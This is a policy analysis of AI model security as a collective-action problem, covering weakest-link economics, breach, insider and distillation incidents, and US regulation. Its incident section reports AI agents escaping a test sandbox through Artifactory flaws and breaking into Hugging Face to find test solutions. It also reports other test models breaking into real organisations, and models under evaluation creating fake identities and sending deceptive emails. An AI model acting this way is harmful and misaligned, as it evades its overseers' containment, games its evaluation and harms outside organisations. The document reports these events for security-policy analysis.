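Sometimes the government needs to persuade only one company to invest. At a cost of 8, B has its own reason to invest once A does. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when such tipping occurs among companies that differ. *Interdependent Security* (Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag, 2002), a Brookings Institution policy paper, concludes that governments may do well to concentrate on a few influential companies. In AI, one of these might be a cloud provider that several developers use. But tipping fails at a cost of 20, because B would rather let A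 pay.

Courts could in theory achieve the same result by making companies compensate others for harm they pass on. A company would then invest whenever protection cost less than (p + q)L, which is 50 here. However, someone would have to prove where the harm began. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag held the bomb that destroyed flight 103, and tracing harm back to a stolen model could be even harder, because the thief might alter the model and use it years later.

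Varian found another problem with making companies pay for every failure. In a weakest-link system, this does not generally produce the right amount of effort. A standard of due care can produce it if companies that fall below the standard must pay when the system fails and companies that meet it owe nothing. Such a standard also lets each company know which of the many possible levels of effort to expect from the others. This is a good argument for a legal minimum in AI security, but a regulator would need some idea of the costs and risks to set the level, and both are uncertain for AI.

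### Harm to others and pressure from competitors

Most of the harm from a stolen or altered AI model could fall on people who have nothing to do with the developer, whereas in the two-company game all the losses fall on the two companies. IFP gives this as one of two reasons to expect AI companies to spend too little on security. Its example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

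Economists call such harms externalities, which discourage spending on security even when there is only one developer. Suppose that a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a $200 million defence would make the theft ten percentage points less likely. On average, the defence would save society $1 billion, but only $100 million of that would go to the developer, so the developer declines to buy it. A subsidy or a legal requirement would change the developer's calculation, but learning that competitors have bought the same defence would not.

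IFP's other reason is competition. Security takes a developer time as well as money, and customers may go to a competitor that moves faster. A developer loses less business this way when its competitors have to protect their systems too. If 5 of the 8 units that protection costs in the game were business lost to an unprotected competitor, a rule binding both companies would reduce the cost to 3. A common regime might also reduce how much security each member needs. According to Anthropic, developers bound by a credible regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

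Some direct evidence of competitive pressure comes from inside a developer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new policy according to Williams and Freund, explained his personal reasons for supporting Anthropic's decision to drop its old commitments. He expected that the old policy would have required protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought Anthropic should not do this alone. He thought it might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry did the same, but he considered that implausible.

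Karnofsky's account fits IFP's argument, but he also wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, assurances between companies will not be enough, and only an enforced rule could change what they do. His evidence also concerns the most demanding level of security, so it is little help in judging whether competition stops a company from adopting less demanding measures.

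Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem", in which one company's protections lose much of their social value if others do not adopt them. In its 2026 framework, Google went further, stating that certain measures would reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The example with one weak developer supports the earlier statement better, because the chance of a theft still fell from 43.0% to 36.7% when only the other four improved their security. A company may see this limited reduction as a reason to support common rules, but it does not show that the company's own efforts are useless.

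### Where the weakest-link model fails

The probability formula counts every theft equally, although some models are worth far more than others. Suppose that stealing the leading developer's model would do 100 units of harm and stealing a trailing developer's would do 10. If the leader has a 5% risk of theft and the trailing developer has a 30% risk, the expected harm is 5 units from the leader and 3 from the trailing developer. Halving the leader's risk would prevent as much harm as cutting the trailing developer's from 30% to 5%. Stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download would add almost no harm, however poorly the model is secured.

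This objection came up in an online discussion of a post by Davidson and Hadshar, who work at the research organisation Forethought. A commenter calculated that an attacker with a 33% chance against each of three projects would have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. The commenter added that this assumed the projects had similar capabilities, and called the assumption a bad one. (The post itself asks whether a single national project would be better, which depends on much more than this sum.)

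A reply in the same discussion argued, fairly, that each project's security should be judged by whether it is good enough for the risk, rather than by how it compares with that of a single project. If all five developers brought their yearly risk down to 0.5%, the yearly chance of any theft would be about 2.5%, and it would hardly matter which of them was the weakest. The weakest developer is a serious worry only while its security is well below the level it needs.

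Independence is another doubtful assumption, because developers share chips, software and suppliers. If each developer's 5% risk came entirely from a single flaw that exposed all five at once, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% rather than 22.6%, but an attacker who found the flaw could take all five models. No matter how the risks are related, the chance of at least one theft is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of them all. With four developers at 5% and one at 30%, it is between 30% and 50%, so the weakest developer still determines the minimum. The best remedy for a shared flaw, though, is to fix the shared component, and raising one company's standards may do little.

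Attackers also respond to defences. Kunreuther and Heal compare this to a burglar alarm with a sign outside the house, which sends burglars to the neighbours. If the four stronger developers halved their risk, but the attackers they turned away raised the weak developer's risk from 30% to 37%, the total risk would return to about 43%, leaving the public no safer.

A company that becomes a more likely target also has more reason to protect itself, which is the opposite of what happens in the airline game. How far this helps depends on how much of the loss the company bears and whether attackers can tell who is well protected. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Because thieves could not tell which cars had one, LoJack discouraged car theft in general, and the owners who paid for it received less than a tenth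 of the benefit. Developers' secrecy about their defences might protect their competitors in a similar way, although a capable attacker can learn much by probing a company's network.

A state that wants the most advanced model may not shift to a less secure developer. If it is trying to overtake the leading developer, an older model from a careless competitor is a poor substitute. Varian's analysis supports this, because it finds that an attacker gives up only when the cost of attacking is high enough relative to the prize, so a more valuable model needs a stronger defence. In this case the leader's security matters most, even if it is already the best in the industry.

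### Which AI risks fit which case

The table matches the main risks to the cases above.

| Risk | Closest case | Where more protection helps most |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal or terrorist group steals any model that could help it make a weapon | Weakest link, among models with that ability | The least secure developer of such a model |
| A state steals the most advanced model to speed up its own AI research | Only the leader's weights matter | The leading developer |
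| An insight that several companies know leaks out | Weakest link, among those who know it | The least careful company |
| An attacker plants backdoors in models | Harms add up across the models' users | Models that many people use for sensitive work |
| A thief uses a stolen model to attack other developers | Interdependent security | All connected companies together |
| A flaw appears in a chip or program that everyone uses | Correlated risks | The supplier |
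| Someone has to invent a defence that others could copy | Best shot | The most capable research group |

The boundary between the first two rows depends on how close the developers are to one another. A state twelve months behind the leader and nine months behind the second developer would gain nine months by stealing the second developer's model. That is three-quarters of what it would gain from the leader's model, possibly at much less risk of failure. In a close race, even a state might therefore choose the easier target, so the leader's security is decisive only when the leader is well ahead.

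These differences affect how a common standard should work. If any model above a certain ability is dangerous, the standard should apply to every developer that has one and can leave out the rest. If the state is targeting the leading developer, a minimum that suits the whole group may be too low for the company that most needs protection.

A minimum standard also does little for the last row. A government cannot usefully require every developer to install tamper-resistant processors that nobody has designed yet. Each company can wait for another to pay for the research and then copy the result, and Hirshleifer found free-riding to be worst in this situation. Public money for one or two capable research groups would probably achieve more than a rule for everyone.

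## Which gaps have incidents exposed?

Some of these problems have already arisen at AI companies. Intruders have come in through suppliers, employees have misused their access, competitors have copied models through ordinary customer accounts, and one developer's failure has harmed another organisation. The company could have prevented the damage alone in some cases, but not when the flaw lay in someone else's product or when several companies each held part of the evidence.

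### Suppliers and shared software

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a scheme that pays outside researchers to find flaws in Anthropic's security. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days to break in but failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

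The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers, internal messages, and contact details for some customers and partners. They did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. However, some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. An intruder looking for algorithmic insights might have found something useful without access to the weights.

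The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the scheme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have an interest in the matter; Cathedral, for example, sells security services to the US government. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Anthropic noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day.

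Many companies use the same software, so other developers may have had the same flaws. Cathedral warned the suppliers, and Anthropic switched the affected services back on only after the suppliers confirmed a fix. One company's test therefore probably protected others without a formal programme. But this depended on Cathedral choosing that software and reporting what it found. If developers had tested their common suppliers together, they might have found the flaws earlier.

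A breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for several model companies, is a clearer example of a gap. Tom's Hardware traces it to an earlier breach at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to AI models. Unauthorised users then used knowledge from the Mercor breach to access Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They could use the model but did not get a copy of it, so Anthropic could withdraw their access.

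Tom's Hardware traces the chain back one step further, to allegedly fake security credentials from a company called Delve. After the incident, some developers reconsidered their contracts with Mercor. A developer can drop a careless contractor but has little control over that contractor's suppliers. A common standard for contractors could help, because without one each developer would have to investigate the same chain of companies separately.

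### Insiders

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the company installed a camera, which filmed one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, entering the room and checking behind the television. According to the criminal complaint, he was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a trial is expected in January.

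Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, covering dozens of meetings in three weeks. At least one meeting was with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Prosecutors also say he photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company and repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

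His purpose is in dispute. The complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors have suggested that he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyers describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. They also wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

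If the allegations are true, OpenAI could protect its weights and still have its conversations leak, the kind of leak that worried the experts in the workshop on insights. A routine check found the device, and OpenAI could have checked more often or put a camera in the room sooner. Other developers could have done little about it, but government help might have been more useful. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. An intelligence agency is more likely than an employer to learn of such an approach, although there is no public evidence that any agency knew about this one in time to warn OpenAI.

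The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has gone further through the courts. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors put the total at more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training models. The charges did not concern any model's weights.

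While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting the second company in China, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make Ding appear to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

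At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that the prosecution was turning Google's staff rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding was sentenced to a year less one day on the remaining counts and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

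Google could have prevented most of this without help from other developers, because the copying went on for nearly a year on a network and cloud service that Google ran. A minimum standard might still have helped if it had required companies to watch for large transfers to personal accounts and an outside tester had attempted such a transfer. The reversed convictions show how hard it is to prove that an insider acted for a state, even when the prosecution has the files and a record of the insider's business dealings.

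### Copying through customer accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using more than 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

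AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copiers' models improved, since a small set of well-chosen questions may improve a model more than a large random one.

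The copiers obtained the model's answers, and through them some of its abilities, but not its weights or code. When TechInformed reported the accusation, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the complaint is about who did it and how they got access. Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on use in certain regions.

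The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo as saying that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as part of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. That unease could explain the memo's timing, but it does not refute Anthropic's figures.

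It is unclear whether distillation is illegal. Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn could not say whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it in his testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Congress has begun work on a bill that would publicly list those responsible for distillation and allow sanctions against them.

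Developers would gain more from working together against distillation than against most other threats. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which may look like ordinary use. A campaign shows up when someone connects the accounts, and a developer can do this only for its own customers. If Anthropic bans a group of accounts, the people behind them can move to OpenAI or Google, which would have to identify them again. Lohn notes that all three companies have accused Chinese developers of copying and thinks the three would benefit from sharing information.

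Sharing would not solve the whole problem, because a developer that sells access to millions of people will always give copiers some useful answers, and copiers can open new accounts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, argues that the US response should also deal with copiers' access to advanced chips. Countermeasures can also leak. Lohn says that a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 revealed a routine designed to spoil models trained on answers from the company's models.

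### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Most of what is publicly known comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. It had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was running them in an environment without direct internet access.

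Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Unable to find the answers properly, agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke in using flaws in its systems and login details that its users had accidentally made public.

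| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an OpenAI team notices unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory and switches it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
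| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert on its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI (2026) reported in earlier public updates that the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

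The two companies have not publicly disagreed about the main facts, but OpenAI is describing its own failure and has revised parts of its account. It first said that a "pre-release model" was involved, then said a week later that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Its first announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its later timeline, the team made that discovery six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI brought in outsiders to check its findings, including the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

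Better contact between the companies would have helped them understand the intrusion sooner. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. OpenAI found the same account. The companies realised they were investigating the same event only when OpenAI got in touch about stolen login details. A common channel for such clues might have saved several days, but it would not have stopped the agents, which had finished by 13 July.

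OpenAI had the best chances to prevent the intrusion. It could have stopped the test in June, or kept it off for longer after finding in July that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The incident-response managers did not know at the time how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to act sooner. Hugging Face had no say in any of these decisions. Kunreuther and Heal described this kind of passed-on risk, although here it began with an accident in a test rather than a thief.

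OpenAI's disclosure also helped a competitor, Anthropic, find its own failures. Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems three times during tests. The Record reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran tests for Anthropic, had left machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated and offline, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The earliest incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed anything before the review in late July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

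OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look for a problem it could have found months earlier, which is the best evidence in these cases that sharing information about failures helps. But Anthropic ran these tests with a specialist partner, and the error arose in their work together, so outside testers can introduce mistakes as well as find them.

### Coordination failures and ordinary failures

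Most of the incidents combined a mistake that one company could have corrected with a problem that it could not solve alone.

| Incident | What one company could have done | What needed others |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Limit what bought-in software could reach | Find flaws in products that many companies use |
| Mercor | Restrict what contractors know and can access | Check the contractor's own suppliers |
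| OpenAI engineer (alleged) | Guard and search meeting rooms | Learn of foreign attempts to recruit staff |
| Ding | Detect a year of copying to a personal account | Little |
| Distillation | Detect linked accounts among its own customers | Follow the same copiers between developers |
| Hugging Face | Stop the tests after the early warnings | Match evidence held by two companies |
| Anthropic's tests | Confirm that the test machines were offline | Learn from a competitor's similar failure |

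Lack of coordination was the main problem only in the distillation campaigns and, to a lesser extent, the Mercor breach. Ordinary failures caused most of the damage in the Ding and Hugging Face cases, both of which happened at companies with large security budgets. Exchanging warnings alone would not have fixed those failures.

A comprehensive programme could do more than exchange warnings. Its testers might have found the weakness that let a Google engineer copy files for a year, and its rules might have required OpenAI to investigate further before restarting its tests. But these incidents support outside checks on each company, which would be useful even if there were only one developer. Fewer incidents support the argument that gaps between companies are a problem.

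### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

No public case shows that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The Ding case comes closest to state-backed theft of a leading developer's technology, but it involved infrastructure, and the espionage convictions did not stand.

A state might well try to steal frontier model weights. Lohn places AI in China's long history of acquiring US technology, which includes the theft of intellectual property from large US technology companies in 2009. Besides hacking, he describes how China has bought data and recruited foreign specialists, and how Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips and copied models through distillation. He gives no example of stolen frontier weights.

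Lohn also warns against assuming that China wants whatever the leading US companies have. In his view, Chinese developers compete mainly by spreading cheap models that are good enough for most uses. China blocks US AI services, and by April 2026 it had bought none of the advanced chips that the US had recently allowed it to buy. But Lohn thinks the reasons to steal are growing. Models such as Mythos are useful for hacking, and a government without access to one may have to steal it to learn what it can do. Developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to a hostile state even without the model.

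The public record would not include a theft that nobody detected. If three thefts had occurred, each with a 20% chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that we had heard of none of them. If each had a 60% chance, that figure would be only 6%. The lack of reported thefts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that developers are good at detecting thefts and willing to disclose them.

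The incidents give mixed evidence on detection. OpenAI found the recording device, and Anthropic noticed part of Cathedral's activity. But Google did not stop Ding's copying for nearly a year, and Anthropic missed its own models' intrusions for about three months. Weights may be easier to monitor than documents because they are larger, but a capable state would try to hide the transfer. It could then use the stolen model secretly for intelligence work, where outsiders would have little chance of recognising the model.

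## What do current AI rules and partnerships cover, and what do they leave out?

Outside rules could address some of these weaknesses, for example by requiring developers to report thefts or by having testers try to steal model weights. Governments and companies have introduced several rules and agreements on frontier AI since 2023. Most deal with what models can do, and only a few cover how well developers guard them.

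### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government networks, uses a classified test that several agencies develop together to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

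The test does not cover how well the developer guards the model. The order's instructions to agencies contain nothing about how AI companies should guard their weights, despite its opening commitment to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Its one passage about protecting models requires "appropriate" safeguards against hackers and insiders, but only for the government's own access. A developer could complete the whole process without anyone having to check whether its researchers keep weights on their laptops.

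The order may help developers indirectly by requiring agencies to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Developers use much of the same software as everyone else, and intruders got into Anthropic's business systems through bought-in software. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury, which has a leading role, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

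The order is less voluntary than it looks. Its section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release them, but the government keeps any powers it has under other laws. The NSA can designate a model whether or not the developer takes part (Breaking Defense, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. In June, the administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government can evidently influence when a model comes out, but there is no public sign that it has used this influence to make a company improve its security.

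### The unpublished testing framework

According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), agencies finished the framework for these reviews by its early August deadline. White House officials discussed it with leading companies on 4 August but chose not to publish it. It was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

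Most of what is known about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, and that officials have not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. This exemption makes sense for preventing theft but makes less sense for preventing tampering, since an attacker who altered an open-weight model just before its release could reach everyone who downloaded it.

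According to Nolan, submitted models stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for the company's own employees. Of the federal measures, this comes closest to a security requirement, but the review lasts at most 30 days, and officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. By then a developer may have used the model internally for months, the period when Banerjee thought it would be most worth stealing.

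Early access for trusted partners may also give outsiders new ways to reach a model. The breach at Mercor, a company that works with Anthropic, helped outsiders reach one of Anthropic's restricted models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch mistakes.

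Semafor was less concerned about the secrecy, arguing that the reviews mainly give the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a capability test secret but a poor one for keeping a security standard secret, because a developer's suppliers and smaller competitors cannot meet requirements they have never seen.

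### Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tests models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

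These agreements are voluntary and concern capabilities. They also allow research on AI security, so a government expert who noticed a weakness in a company's defences could presumably mention it, but the company would decide what to do. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists five developers, and Meta is not among them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the results. That may have become a bigger problem in June, when the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

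Government testing also creates a new security risk. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see everything the models can do. Criminals would want these versions too. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Government testers may cause harm themselves. Nolan reports that in July 2026, models that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. A programme that relies on government testers would have to set a security standard for them as well as for developers.

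### Help for "willing" companies under NSPM-11

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c), which deals directly with protecting developers, gave the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

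The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help vetting staff, protection for data centres, and research that companies cannot do alone. Agencies may also offer technical support like that given to defence contractors. This resembles much of what IFP wanted the state to supply.

The memorandum requires only the agencies to act. They must develop partnerships, but a partnership "may" include any of these forms of help, and a company can decline all of them. The memorandum sets no security level, no schedule for mock attacks and no way to confirm that a company has fixed the problems testers found. It also depends on funding from Congress. The developer with the weakest security would gain most from such help, but it may also be the least willing to let government testers see its network.

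Section 5(e) orders agencies to write baseline security practices for the government bodies that use AI for national security, so these practices do not apply to a developer's own servers. The government does intend to impose one requirement on developers through its contracts, which is that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge.

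Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government uses contracts because it depends on models it did not build. The demand followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, so it targets developers as well as foreign saboteurs. It gives some protection against secret modification, but only to models used for national security, so a bank that buys a commercial model from the same developer gets no such guarantee.

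### What followed the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. There has been no public account of which companies joined, what help they received or whether anyone tested their defences. Some of this work would be secret, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that agencies missed the deadline.

Agencies did share one kind of threat information. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported the same warning. The warning could benefit every developer, including those with no partnership, and it was among the easiest forms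 of help to give because the agencies did not have to enter any company's network.

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter includes a review of how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

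A case made public in December suggests that the government can do little when it fears a theft. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

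This work resembles an algorithmic insight. Theft was only one of the officials' concerns, and they might have wanted a pause even if the companies' security had been perfect. But when officials doubt that a company can keep such work secret, their main options are currently to ask it to stop or to offer help it can refuse. They have no standard for protecting insights that they could require the company to meet.

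### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

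The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concern how models behave, so the accord may not provide the outside check on security that the companies' own frameworks lack. Companies promise to monitor models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that models do not hack other systems. An auditor could confirm all of this without checking whether an intruder could copy a model's weights. An audit might still uncover a backdoor, since a model with one does not behave as its developer intended.

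The accord is voluntary. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill some of these gaps later.

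An auditor hired by several developers could compare their defences and spread good methods, but it could also repeat one mistake at all of them. Nolan reports that Irregular, the firm whose tests accidentally gave Anthropic's models internet access, made the same kind of error in a test for Meta. Meta's model then broke into another company's system and changed things there.

### California and New York

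California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own people. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

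SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer could comply by accurately describing weak security but could face a penalty for promising strong security and falling short, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The law does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, because a company that materially changes its promises must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It also protects certain employees who report violations, which might help a researcher who sees colleagues breaking the company's security rules.

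The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from publishing a framework, even if they train equally capable models. This spares them a cost they may struggle to meet, but a small company with a very capable model could also have the weakest security.

The law does little to expose thefts of model weights. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Stealing or altering a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it for espionage, a developer that discovered the theft would probably not have to report it under this criterion.

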